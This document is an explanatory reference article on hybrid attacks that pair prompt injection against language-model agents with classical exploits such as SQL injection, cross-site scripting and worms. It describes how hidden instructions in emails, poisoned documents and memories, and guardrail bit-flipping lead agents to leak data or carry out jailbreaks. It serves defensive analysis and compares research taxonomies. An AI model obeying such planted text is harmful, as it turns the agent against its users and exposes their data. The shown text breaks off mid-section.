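# Hybrid prompt injection attacks: classical exploits and malware combined with attacks on language-model agents

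## What counts as a hybrid attack

A hybrid prompt injection attack combines prompt injection with a classical exploit or piece of malware, of the kind attackers used against websites and office computers long before language models existed. Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The combination matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act, for example by running commands or sending email.

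In an invented example, a shop gives its support staff a mail assistant, an agent that reads incoming messages, looks up orders in the customer database and sends replies. The lookup tool takes an order number from the model and pastes it unchecked into a database query. An attacker sends a message that appears to be about a late parcel but also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to use a certain string as the order number. The model passes the string to the lookup tool. Because the string contains query syntax, it changes the query, and the database returns every customer's orders instead of a single order. The assistant then includes the result in its reply to the attacker.

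Two faults made this possible. The model acted on text it was only meant to read, and the lookup tool let an input value change the meaning of a query. The attacker needed both because the assistant was the only way to reach the lookup tool.

### Why the model follows the message

The shop's message is an indirect prompt injection, meaning one hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. It works because the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model predicts each new token from the whole sequence before it, and nothing in that calculation separates instructions from other text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security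 Centre, concludes that developers may never be able to rule the attack out completely. They can put markers around the customer's message or train the model to give the developer's instructions priority. Both measures make a successful injection less likely, but neither guarantees protection, because the markers are just more tokens and training only makes the model more likely to put the developer's instructions first.

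Programmers quickly found it hard to separate instructions from data in language models. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) wished in September 2022 for an interface with separate slots for each. Niel Thiart pointed out that one OpenAI model already had such slots, and injections in the data slot still worked. Riley Goodside, whose examples had set off the discussion, proposed putting the data in quotation marks inside a fixed format. Brian Mastenbrook bypassed this defense with text that imitated a finished translation followed by new instructions. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

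A successful injection in a plain chatbot produces bad text, whereas in an agent it produces actions that run with the agent's permissions. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an unprivileged outsider can steer into making requests on the outsider's behalf. David C advises assuming that an injection could do the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. For the shop, this means assuming that any stranger with an email address could do that much damage.

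Willison's rule of thumb for spotting dangerous designs is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a route for sending data out. The mail assistant has all three, and each is a reason the shop wanted it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties the severity of an injection to the privileges, interfaces and tools of the application around the model, so the same hostile text might spoil a summary in one product and run a program in another.

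### The classical techniques

The flaw in the shop's lookup tool is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query many databases. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that build a query from outside text without neutralising its special characters, so that the database treats part of the text as a command. An attacker can then read, change or delete records. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the values so that the database never treats a value as a command.

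Cross-site scripting is an attack on a website's visitors. The attacker gets a script into one of the site's pages, for example through a comment field that displays whatever people type, and each visitor's browser runs the script as if it belonged to the site. The script can then do much of what the visitor's login permits.

Cross-site request forgery also abuses a login, but it doesn't need a script on the target site. While a customer is logged in to a bank, a hostile page on another site makes their browser send the bank a request. The browser attaches the login automatically, and the bank's server doesn't adequately check that the customer meant to send the request. MITRE's *CWE-352* lists the confused deputy among the component weaknesses, which makes this the closest classical relative of prompt injection against an agent.

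Remote code execution means running the attacker's program on a machine the attacker does not own. Many methods can produce it. SQL injection sometimes does, because certain database servers include a function for running system commands. An attacker can also achieve it through an agent with access to a command line.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. IEEE, the engineering society, distinguishes it from a virus, which must attach itself to an existing program or file to spread.

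Command and control is the channel through which an attacker sends new orders to a compromised system. Attackers commonly disguise it as normal traffic to avoid detection, according to MITRE's *Command and Control* in its catalogue of attackers' methods.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises software before it reaches its users, who then install it themselves. One altered code library can end up in every product that depends on it.

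### A test with two questions

Writers use the word "hybrid" loosely. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) applies it to the convergence of prompt injection with traditional exploits, and lists combinations with cross-site scripting, request forgery and SQL injection. All three authors work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection. A list of combinations doesn't show whether the two halves of an attack depend on each other. This reference uses its own test to decide that, described next, which is not an industry standard.

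An attack counts as a hybrid only if it would fail if the model ignored the injected text, and would also fail if somebody fixed the classical weakness. Small changes to the shop example give cases that meet both conditions, either one alone, or neither.

| Attack on the shop's records | Works if the model ignores the text? | Works after a fix to the classical weakness? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
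| A message gets the assistant to pass query syntax to the faulty lookup tool | No | No | Hybrid |
| A message gets the assistant to forward recent invoices with its ordinary mail tool | No | Yes | Prompt injection alone |
| The attacker types query syntax into a faulty search box on the shop's public site | Yes | No | Classical exploit alone |
| The attacker sends the invoice message and also uses the faulty search box | Yes | Yes | Two separate attacks |

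The distinction matters in practice because an ordinary software repair stops a hybrid attack, even if the model remains as easy to mislead as before. No such repair exists for the message about the invoices, because every tool involved worked as its developer intended.

MITRE applies a similar idea when it classifies cross-site request forgery as a "composite", meaning that several weaknesses must be present together and removing any of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. MITRE also allows for a component that is not essential but changes the nature of the whole. The two-question test is stricter and does not count such a component. If an injection only makes a working exploit faster or harder to notice, the attack still counts as classical. Some readers will find that too narrow, but it stops vendors from presenting an old bug as a new kind of threat just because a chatbot is involved.

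Applying the test also takes some judgement. A model's output varies, and the same message may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so "succeed" has to mean succeed at a meaningful rate. Some classical techniques, such as a worm's self-copying or a command channel, don't exploit a fixable flaw. For these, the test is whether the attack would reach its goal without the technique.

Agents that write entire database queries are the hardest case to classify. Willison was experimenting in 2022 with prompts that turned plain-language questions into SQL. An attacker who can inject instructions into such a system may only need to ask for the payments table. Parameterised queries give no protection, because the model supplies the command as well as the values. McHugh and colleagues count this as a hybrid attack, but it looks more like prompt injection against an agent with too much access, because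 an outsider could exploit the database account's loose permissions only through the model. Those permissions could still be called a classical weakness, since tighter ones would stop the attack.

### Two directions

In the shop example, the injection comes first and makes the classical exploit possible, because the attacker can reach the faulty tool only through the model. Cross-site scripting may follow the same pattern. The injected text gets the model to write a script into its answer, and a web application displays the answer without sanitizing it. McHugh and colleagues attribute this weakness to developers mainly validating what users type while treating the model's output as trusted.

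A classical exploit can also come first and plant the injection. Suppose the assistant also answers employees' questions from a store of internal policy documents, and a form on the public website has an SQL injection flaw that lets an outsider write to that store. The attacker adds a paragraph of instructions to the refund policy. Days later, an employee asks about refunds, the assistant retrieves the document, and the model follows the instructions. The attack would have failed if the shop had fixed the form or if the model had ignored the added paragraph, though in the second case the refund policy would still have contained some odd wording.

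Attackers have used classical exploits to plant malicious content on websites for years. MITRE records that in 2008 they compromised many web servers with a single SQL injection string, then altered the websites to serve malicious code to visitors. Attackers could plant text aimed at a language model in the same way. The text might go unnoticed for a long time, because instructions in a database can stay dormant until an AI system processes them, as McHugh and colleagues observe. Brodt and colleagues note that a single poisoned source can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

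Most prompt injections don't need a classical exploit to reach an agent, because anyone can send an email or publish a web page. An injection delivered this way is ordinary indirect prompt injection unless a classical exploit comes later in the chain. A database exploit, by contrast, lets an attacker place an injection where outsiders normally cannot write.

### Two things that are not hybrid attacks

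An attack does not count as hybrid when the criminal is the model's own user, such as someone who asks a language model to write malware or sets an agent to break into a company's network. The model is following instructions from the person it was built to follow, so there is no injection. This is true even if the attack does great damage or uses every technique defined above.

Malware that seeks out machines with agents on them is not a hybrid attack if the language model plays no part in it. Such machines make good targets because agents often have access to passwords and keys, but malware can copy the keys from a file and send them away without using the model. Brodt and colleagues similarly limit "promptware", their name for prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an application. They exclude memory-corruption exploits and other traditional attacks on software that happens to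 contain a model. The attack can count as a hybrid if the malware writes instructions into a file that the agent reads at its next start and depends on the agent to carry them out, because the malware has then placed an injection.

### Who found prompt injection

Several people have a claim to discovering prompt injection. The earliest dated claim is in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), which recounts a private report to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about GPT-3, then a leading language model. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. On 13 May, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked publicly whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack". Willison later credited that user with coining the term. On 5 September, the preprint *Evaluating the Susceptibility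 of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) described a major vulnerability in GPT-3. Preamble counts this preprint as its own research.

Goodside made the flaw famous on 11 September with a Twitter post. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told it to output something else, and GPT-3 did. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, apparently without knowing of the earlier use. Within the week, Twitter users were getting a recruitment company's bot to give absurd and threatening replies. On 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat cross-site scripting and SQL injection, but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

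Preamble published its account on 22 September, and a day later its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a reader's comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (2022). That December, in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credited Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the public release. Accounts still differ. McHugh and colleagues, including Cefalu, date the discovery to May 2022, while Brodt and colleagues, including Schneier, begin in September with a post on X and Willison's name for the problem. Preamble has a commercial interest in being first, but its preprint predates Goodside's post by six days, and a private report in May is compatible with a public naming in September.

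In the translation example, the person typing to the model was also the attacker, whereas in indirect injection the attacker is outside the conversation. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. For instance, invisible text on a web page could affect Bing Chat when a user had it open beside the page in Microsoft's browser. The paper also described attacks through emails and public code repositories.

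Greshake and colleagues borrowed from classical security. They argued that text retrieved by a model could act like arbitrary code, and they outlined a small injection that makes the model fetch a larger one. They also foresaw injections that persist in an assistant's memory, fetch new instructions from an attacker's server, or spread as worms through email programs that both read and send messages. They thought it conceivable that every known cybersecurity threat could be mapped onto applications built around language models.

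## Three ways of classifying hybrid attacks

An investigator who knows that an attack is hybrid still wants to know how the hostile text arrived, what happened once the model followed it, and how much access the attacker had at the start. In 2025 and 2026, three groups of researchers published classification schemes, each centred on a different one of these questions. The schemes give different descriptions of the attack on the shop's mail assistant, in which a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant exploit a faulty database tool.

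### Sorting by delivery, payload and spread

McHugh and colleagues classify attacks in three ways. The delivery vector is the route by which the hostile text arrives, the attack modality is the kind of payload, and the propagation behaviour is how the attack spreads or persists.

| Axis | Class | Attacks in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vector | Direct | The attacker types an override, or steers a conversation bit by bit until the model's behaviour shifts |
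| Delivery vector | Indirect | The text waits in a web page, a document or email, a database, or another program's reply |
| Attack modality | Multimodal | Images, audio or video carry the instructions, sometimes in a form that takes effect only when the model converts one medium into another |
| Attack modality | Code injection | The model writes or runs harmful code, or the attacker alters the templates and settings that supply its standing instructions |
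| Attack modality | Hybrid | The injection works together with cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery or SQL injection |
| Propagation behaviour | Recursive | The model's output contains further prompts that go on changing its behaviour |
| Propagation behaviour | Autonomous | The text passes between agents inside one system, or copies itself through email and documents as a worm |

The hybrid class has three variants. The scripting variant, in which a website displays a script written by the model, affected the chatbot DeepSeek. In the request-forgery variant, an agent can use its own privileges to carry out several steps across connected services, whereas an ordinary forged request triggers one action that the attacker chose in advance. In the SQL variant, the model writes a database query that the attacker had no right to run.

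The attack on the mail assistant is classified as indirect in delivery, because it arrives through a document, a category in which McHugh and colleagues include email. Its modality is hybrid, in the SQL variant. The propagation axis has no class for it, because the attack runs once and does not spread. Even so, the shop can see from the two labels that it has a database problem as well as a mail problem, which it could not see from the term "prompt injection" alone.

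The labels are a poor guide to choosing a fix, though. The SQL label covers both an agent that writes entire queries, where parameterised queries don't help, and the shop's lookup tool, where they are the one fix that works. A developer who relied on the label might therefore leave them out of the lookup tool.

All three variants also start with the injection and end with the classical exploit. The delivery axis covers text stored in a database, such as the altered refund policy, but has no way to record that a classical exploit put it there.

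McHugh and colleagues call their axes orthogonal, meaning that an attack's position on one doesn't determine its position on the others. This is broadly true, but the classes within the modality axis overlap. The paper lists CVE-2024-5565 under code injection. This flaw in the database assistant Vanna.AI let attackers run code through SQL and Python the model had written. But model-written SQL also defines the SQL variant of the hybrid class, and the definitions don't specify which label applies. An image with hidden instructions that make a model write a malicious script is both multimodal and hybrid. The classes overlap because "multimodal" describes the medium of the hostile text, while the other two classes describe what the text produces. Two people counting hybrid attacks with this axis could therefore reach different totals from the same cases.

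Worms are hard to classify for a different reason. McHugh and colleagues place them on the propagation axis and reserve the word "hybrid" for combinations with traditional web exploits, so an email worm made of prompts would not carry the hybrid label under their scheme. Yet self-copying is a classical malware technique, and such a worm needs both the injection and the copying to reach a thousand mailboxes. It therefore passes the two-question test without involving a website.

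The following year, McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, wrote that such taxonomies, including his own team's, classify the campaign and treat the prompt as "a black box". He proposed recording seven components instead. Five belong to the hostile text itself:

- the carrier, an innocent-looking cover such as a bug report;
- concealment from people or filters;
- the context-break, wording or symbols that make the model treat what follows as new instructions;
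- privilege escalation;
- the payload.

The other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, describe how the text gets in and how the results get out. Persistence has a separate field, so dormant database text no longer has to be filed awkwardly under delivery.

The payload entry can record the classical half of an attack. Its "sink" field gives the kind of weakness the payload reaches, such as one in a database or a web page, and another field records how the attacker has manipulated a tool's input. In the shop example, the carrier is the complaint about a late parcel, the concealment is white text, the sink is a database and the return channel is email. The manipulated order number has its own entry, so the record can distinguish the faulty lookup tool from a model that writes entire queries.

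McHugh describes a similar attack pattern that worked in an authorised test against a group of agents managing customer accounts. The attack passed query syntax to a database tool by presenting the request as an internal diagnostic. He argues that a detector checking only the chat and one checking only for SQL would each miss half of the attack. This is plausible, but he infers it from the attack's structure and reports no test of either detector.

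### Sorting by stage

Brodt and colleagues borrow their structure from the Cyber Kill Chain, a 2011 model in which the defence company Lockheed Martin divided a network intrusion into stages. In a companion essay, they describe their version as a vocabulary for policymakers and security practitioners. It covers promptware, which they define very broadly as any input (text, image or sound) that someone supplies to an application built on a language model to exploit the model and cause malicious activity with the application's permissions.

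An early version of the paper listed five stages and treated command and control as an advanced form of persistence. The later version lists seven stages.

| Stage | What the attacker gains | The shop's mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the material the model is reading | The email arrives with its hidden instruction |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its safety training would normally prevent | Probably absent, since looking up an order is routine |
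| Reconnaissance | The model discloses which data, tools and services it can reach | Absent if the attacker already knows about the lookup tool |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available for later use | Not needed, though the email stays in the mailbox |
| Command and control | The model fetches new orders from the attacker | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, devices or users | Arguable, since the text came by email and acts on a database |
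| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The reply contains every customer's orders |

Privilege escalation usually means moving from a limited account to a more powerful one. Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to exercise abilities that its training has taught it to withhold. If the model would perform the requested action anyway, the attacker needs only initial access. The shop's attack therefore involves no escalation in this sense, even though it lets an outsider read the customer database. McHugh splits the term into "alignment bypass", which is defeating a model's refusals, and "capability abuse", which is misusing permissions an agent already holds. The shop's attack is capability abuse, as are many attacks in which an agent acts as a confused deputy.

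Reconnaissance also comes later than in Lockheed Martin's sequence, which puts it first because intruders study a target before they break in. Promptware reconnaissance uses the victim's model to gather information, so it cannot begin until the model is following the attacker's text. An attacker can still do research beforehand, and someone who had learned about the shop's lookup tool from a former employee could skip the stage.

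Persistence can be retrieval-dependent or retrieval-independent. In the retrieval-dependent kind, the injected text sits in a store that the application searches, such as old emails or the shop's policy documents. It takes effect only when a user's question resembles it closely enough for the search to return it. A poisoned refund policy, for example, would affect only employees who asked about refunds. Searches often favour recent material, so the text tends to lose its effect as newer documents accumulate. In the retrieval-independent kind, the text is saved in a memory that the application loads into every conversation, so it takes effect whatever the user asks. If the shop's assistant had a poisoned memory, it would affect all employees from the next message onwards.

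Command and control depends on persistence, if persistence is defined loosely. The attacker leaves a standing instruction telling the model to check an outside page and do what it finds there, then edits the page whenever the orders change. Without that instruction, the model would have no reason to return to the page. Brodt and colleagues count instructions as persistent if they survive beyond a single run of the model, so they recognise command and control in Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant whose foothold lasted for one session. If persistence has to outlive the session, as it does for most malware, Reprompt has command and control without persistence.

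Because no later stage requires command and control, an attack can skip it and move straight to lateral movement. Brodt and colleagues describe three mechanisms for lateral movement: the injected text may copy itself into outgoing messages, use an assistant's broad permissions to act on other applications, or travel along a pipeline in which one program's output becomes the next one's input. At the last stage, the risk of damage also depends on whether a person must confirm the application's actions.

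The stages are most useful to defenders as a list of places to intervene. Brodt and colleagues advise assuming that some injections will get in and obstructing the stages that follow. The shop could require an employee's approval before the assistant sends records belonging to more than one customer. That would stop the last stage even if the model had been misled and the lookup tool were still broken.

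The stages are a weak way to recognise hybrid attacks, though. SQL injection does not appear in the shop's column, although it is a reason the final stage succeeded. An email that got the assistant to forward recent invoices would fill in almost the same rows without any classical exploit. The number of stages is also a poor measure of harm, since the shop loses its entire order history in an attack with only two clear stages.

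Excluding memory-corruption exploits and other traditional attacks leaves another gap. The exclusion makes sense for a bug that would let an attacker take over a computer whether or not a model was running on it. It makes less sense when an injection gets an agent to open a file that then exploits a memory error in the program reading it. That attack needs both parts, so it is hybrid, but only the injection counts as promptware. Brodt and colleagues apply a similar limit to command and control. If an injection leads to remote code execution and the attacker installs ordinary malware, they place the malware's channel outside the prompt layer. A hybrid attack can therefore be coded with fewer stages because its classical part carried out the later ones, which affects their comparison of 36 cases coded this way.

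Their own examples sometimes cross the boundary. One example of financial harm is the 2025 theft of cryptocurrency from AiXBT, an AI trading agent. The thief gained access to the agent's dashboard and then queued malicious commands there. That looks like a classical break-in that delivered instructions to a model, and the definition of promptware covers only the instructions.

Brodt and colleagues call the scheme a tool for structured thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy", and accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. The stages still work well for describing a single attack. Statistics based on them need more care, because the count depends on how merged stages and doubtful ones, such as the shop's possible lateral movement, are treated.

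### Sorting by access and goal

The third scheme begins with the attacker's starting position. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) studies "compound AI systems", which are pipelines that combine several language models with databases and ordinary software. Its unit is the "gadget", a single attack technique that may achieve little alone but can serve as a step in a chain. Gadgets come from three layers. The algorithm layer includes jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned training data. The software layer includes SQL injection and malicious code packages. The hardware layer includes timing leaks and attacks that flip individual bits in a computer's memory.

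The researchers collected 100 papers on algorithmic attacks and 100 entries on AI software from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They sorted the gadgets by the security property that each one breaks:

- Confidentiality means that training data, model details and restricted database entries stay secret.
- Integrity means that nobody tampers with the components, the queries or the stored knowledge.
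- Safety means that the output is neither harmful nor wrong.
- Availability means that the pipeline keeps running.
- Authorization means that nobody gains access beyond what the owner has granted.

They also distinguish three levels of attacker. A remote attacker can send queries and add files, but cannot see how the pipeline works. A privileged attacker controls part of the pipeline, such as the training data, the document store or the collection of tools. A hardware attacker can observe or disturb the processors, memory and connections that the pipeline runs on. Attackers can move up these levels, as when a remote attacker uses an injection to gain privileged access. A privileged attacker might then reach the precise timers needed for certain hardware attacks.

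A user of the framework specifies the pipeline, the attacker's goal and the attacker's level. A language model then helps search for a chain. It outlines a sequence of weakness types, chooses specific gadgets that suit the pipeline's components, and tries them. Failed attempts are used to guide the search, which continues until a chain succeeds or time runs out.

Attackers combine gadgets because one gadget can remove an obstacle to another. A jailbreak often depends on exact wording, so a component that rephrases incoming queries will spoil it. In their main demonstration, Banerjee and colleagues propose crashing that component through a software flaw, since many pipelines treat it as optional and carry on without it. The attacker then flips bits in the memory of the guardrail, a separate model that screens requests. This corrupts the guardrail's copy of the query but not the main model's,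 so the jailbreak reaches the main model unchanged. The researchers calculated the success rate partly from earlier hardware studies.

The framework describes the attack on the mail assistant as a short chain, in which a remote attacker who wants to breach confidentiality combines prompt injection from the algorithm layer with SQL injection from the software layer. Unlike the other two schemes, it lists the two injections as separate steps in order, so the shop can see two places to break the chain.

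The classification fits less well in the details. Banerjee and colleagues list SQL injection as a breach of integrity because it can alter stored data. The shop's attacker only reads data, so a search restricted to confidentiality gadgets could miss the SQL injection. They also assign indirect prompt injection to a privileged attacker with administrator access to the document store, although the shop's attacker needs only an email address. Elsewhere they acknowledge that an attacker can poison public sources such as Wikipedia, but someone designing a mail assistant from the list of attacker levels might still underestimate the danger from strangers.

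The opposite worry about the hardware level is that the scheme will lead people to prepare for attackers they may never face. The demonstration assumes that the attacker can run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail. Earlier research has shown that attackers can arrange this in public clouds, but it is a lot of work for someone who could send a malicious email instead. The attack also doesn't apply to an agent whose operator shares no hardware with outsiders.

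This attacker also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. Unlike a remote attacker, they know the pipeline's design, but they don't control any of its components as a privileged attacker would. They can disturb shared memory without administrator rights or physical access to the machine. Access to shared hardware is a separate kind of access rather than a step above the others, because an attacker can rent it without first gaining the lower levels of access.

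Many of the chains aren't hybrid prompt injection attacks. In the main demonstration, the pipeline's own user attacks the model's safety training, so no outsider's text overrides a user's instructions. Banerjee and colleagues also list three shorter compositions. One reads signals from a computer's internal connections to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and it contains no injected instruction. Another is a supply-chain attack that hides a malicious code package in a published model. The package sends users' queries to the attacker, and would do so even if the model ignored every hostile prompt.

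The remaining composition comes much closer. It uses a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building language-model applications, that allows SQL injection through a crafted prompt. The attacker uses the flaw to put false information into the document store, which the model later retrieves and repeats. The opening steps pass the two-question test, because the crafted prompt has to steer the model into producing the harmful query, and the chain would end there if the toolkit's developers had fixed the flaw. In the later steps, the model only repeats the false information and doesn't obey a planted instruction.

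The gadget approach also exposes a weakness in the test of whether an attack would survive a repair. Banerjee and colleagues list several substitutes for the code-injection flaw that crashes the rephrasing component, including arithmetic errors, memory overflows and text patterns that overload a program, and they say their list of software flaws is not exhaustive. Fixing one flaw would stop the chain as written, but an attacker with a substitute could rebuild it. The repair may be enough in a small system like the shop's, where one faulty tool stands between the model and the records, but in a pipeline with hundreds of software dependencies it may remove only one of the attacker's options.

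### Why the labels do not line up

These three schemes are a small sample. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels for attacks on language models and found that they were organised along incompatible lines, including delivery route, stage of attack and type of harm. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) uses another division, into input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents. A count of "hybrid" attacks under one scheme cannot be compared with a count of four-stage attacks under another, even when both draw on the same incidents.

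Damianakis and Psounis propose sorting injections only by how the text gets the model to comply, for instance by disguising its source or offering the model a reason to obey. Of the 1,488 categories in the 44 schemes, 779 fit their classification and 709 describe something else. In the shop's attack, the classification covers only the persuasive wording of the email. It excludes the white text on a white background as a matter of delivery and the attacker's request as a matter of goals, and it does not cover the faulty database tool. The classification may well help people test models, but it was not designed to describe the software around them.

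Their treatment of overlap is more helpful. They found that attacks usually combine several techniques, and they consider it normal for one attack to have several labels. On that view, the overlap between code injection and hybrid attacks in the 2025 taxonomy does little harm if analysts can apply both labels, but it becomes a problem when they must choose one, as they would for a chart whose categories add up to 100 per cent. McHugh's later scheme allows several labels and adds rules for assigning them, though he expects analysts to disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins.

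Multiple labels don't establish that an attack is hybrid. The labels "prompt injection" and "SQL injection" fit the shop's mail attack, but they would also fit if a criminal sent the invoice email and separately exploited the public search box. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to record what each step contributed to the next. Cascade's ordered chains come closest to doing this, but its search accepts any chain that works, so a successful chain may include a gadget the attacker didn't need. An analyst can check for this by removing each step in turn and running the attack again.

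## Do existing threat models keep the two halves apart?

An analyst who gives the shop's mail attack two unconnected labels loses sight of how one step led to the other. Some researchers think defenders make the same mistake in their threat models. A threat model is an account of what an organisation is protecting, who might attack it and by what routes. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

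1. Web defences inspect what users send in and trust what the model produces.
2. Model defences inspect prompts and ignore flaws in the software and hardware around the model.
3. An attack chain that crosses from one side to the other therefore escapes both.

In the shop, a firewall protects the public website but doesn't inspect the customer's email. A filter on incoming mail checks for hostile instructions and might let through a polite request to use an unusual order number. The lookup tool then accepts the order number because it comes from the shop's own assistant.

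### The support for each premise

McHugh and colleagues make the claim about web defences and discuss three common ones. A web application firewall compares incoming requests with the patterns of known attacks. A script filter removes code from what visitors type. A request token is a secret value that a website puts in its pages and requires with each request, so a hostile page elsewhere cannot forge a request.

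An injection could get past the firewall, the filter and the request token. The attacker's message may be an ordinary sentence or an encoded string, so the firewall and the filter detect no script in it. The script first appears in the model's answer, after the input checks have finished. A request token doesn't help against an agent working inside a logged-in session, because the agent's requests come from that session.

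The claim about model defences comes mainly from Banerjee and colleagues, who write that AI security research concentrates on risks specific to models, such as leaked training data and unsafe answers, and largely neglects ordinary software and hardware flaws. Guardrails, the models that screen requests, work on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the links between components. An attack on a guardrail's memory doesn't depend on the model's design, so it can keep working after developers retrain the model. Investigators who read only the model's logs may never find the cause.

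Brodt and colleagues add that most studies stop at the first two stages of an attack, which are getting the text in and overcoming the model's refusals. They think this encourages people to believe that an accurate enough classifier would solve the problem. Their complaint only partly supports the premise, because most of the later stages they want studied still run on prompts and their definition of promptware excludes ordinary exploits. They do note that an injection leading to remote code execution may start a second, conventional attack, which a plan concerned only with the model would not cover.

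All three papers rely on published research and individual attacks. They don't examine the threat models that companies have written, so they are better evidence of what researchers have studied than of what defenders know. Each software flaw that Banerjee and colleagues collected was already on record. Developers patched several of them promptly, although attackers can still exploit a flaw on any installation without the patch.

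### The missing benchmarks

McHugh and colleagues write in their abstract that recent benchmarks show web application firewalls, script filters and request tokens failing against AI-enhanced attacks, but the body of the paper reports no such measurement. The test results they cite measure how well models, and defences built for models, handle injected text. In the introduction, they acknowledge "limited studies" of how often hybrid attacks succeed in the wild, yet in the same sentence they assert that these attacks can systematically evade traditional controls.

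For the web controls, the paper relies on explanation and a few individual cases. In the main case, the chatbot DeepSeek produced a script, which its website then ran. According to the paper's list of steps, the website displays the model's output without checking it for scripts. The case therefore shows what happens when a control is missing, not that the control fails when it is present.

McHugh and colleagues also give a doubtful explanation when they write that Content Security Policy filters treat AI-generated content as trusted. A Content Security Policy is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser about which scripts may run on its pages. The browser applies the rules in the same way whether a model or a visitor wrote the text. A policy that forbids scripts embedded in the page will block one in a chatbot's answer, and a lax policy will let it run.

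Researchers could test the abstract's claim with a simple experiment. They would send the same script to the same website, once typed directly and once written by the model, and switch each control on and off. The claim would be right if the controls stopped the typed script but missed the model-written one.

Another reason to want that test is that the paper was written by employees of Preamble, which sells AI security products. The paper describes Preamble's patented methods as a foundational layer of defence and recommends selective use of conventional controls, with firewalls kept for "legacy compatibility". The mechanism it describes is still plausible, and the DeepSeek case shows that at least one real product was built with too much trust in its model's output. The paper does not measure how often conventional controls miss such attacks.

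### What the OWASP lists cover

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, keeps separate lists of the top risks for web applications, applications built on language models, and agents.

According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the current web list is the 2025 edition, which draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications. Its first category is broken access control and its fifth is injection, which has a matching entry in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. OWASP (2026) published the current language-model list on 3 August 2026. The agent list dates from December 2025, when OWASP (2025) said that more than 100 security researchers had contributed to it.

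OWASP's language-model list has connected the two halves since its first edition in 2023, two years before McHugh and colleagues published their paper. The connection is in entry LLM02, "Insecure Output Handling". This counts against the separation argument, even though a company whose website includes an agent might need all three lists.

The next version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, explains that because a prompt can control a model's output, passing that output unchecked to another program is similar to giving the user indirect access to that program. The possible results include cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them. Respan also lists remote code execution among the results the 2026 version covers. The academic paper *Insecure output handling in large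 language models* distinguishes several types of web attack that are possible when an application mishandles a model's output.

The 2026 edition widened the entry further. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a company that sells web security scanners, the entry now includes terminals and code editors that obey control characters in a model's output. It also includes programs that automatically fetch any outside file the output mentions, since the request can carry private data to an attacker.

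At the same time, the entry fell from fifth place to tenth. Advait Patel, a software developer quoted by the security vendor ReversingLabs, attributed the fall to other risks becoming more urgent and warned that output handling was still not safe. A team that works down the list with limited time will reach the entry that connects the two halves last.

The shop's attack involves four entries on the 2026 list. The hidden text is prompt injection, and passing the order number unchecked to the lookup tool is improper output handling. The tool's ability to read every customer's orders is excessive agency, which includes giving a model more permissions than its task needs. The reply to the attacker is sensitive information disclosure. A shop that checked all four would have found the attack, but it would have had to work out for itself that the prompt injection made the improper output handling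 exploitable.

The list is less useful when the classical exploit comes first. Invicti reports that the 2026 prompt injection entry covers hostile text stored in an assistant's memory or document collection, so it would cover the altered refund policy. But the faulty web form that let an outsider alter the policy belongs on the web list. A team using only the language-model list could clean up the document without fixing the form.

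In 2026, OWASP also distinguished more firmly between a model that is a component of an application and one that acts, with tools, a memory and effects on other systems. Its language-model list covers the first kind and its agent list the second. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives goal hijacking and rogue agents as examples of agent risks. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two kinds, according to Respan, and OWASP advises reading both lists. The shop's assistant would need both of these lists and the web list.

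### MITRE's catalogues and the vulnerability records

MITRE also splits its material on attacks between two catalogues. ATT&CK describes how attackers break into conventional computer systems, and ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE, covers both kinds of system.

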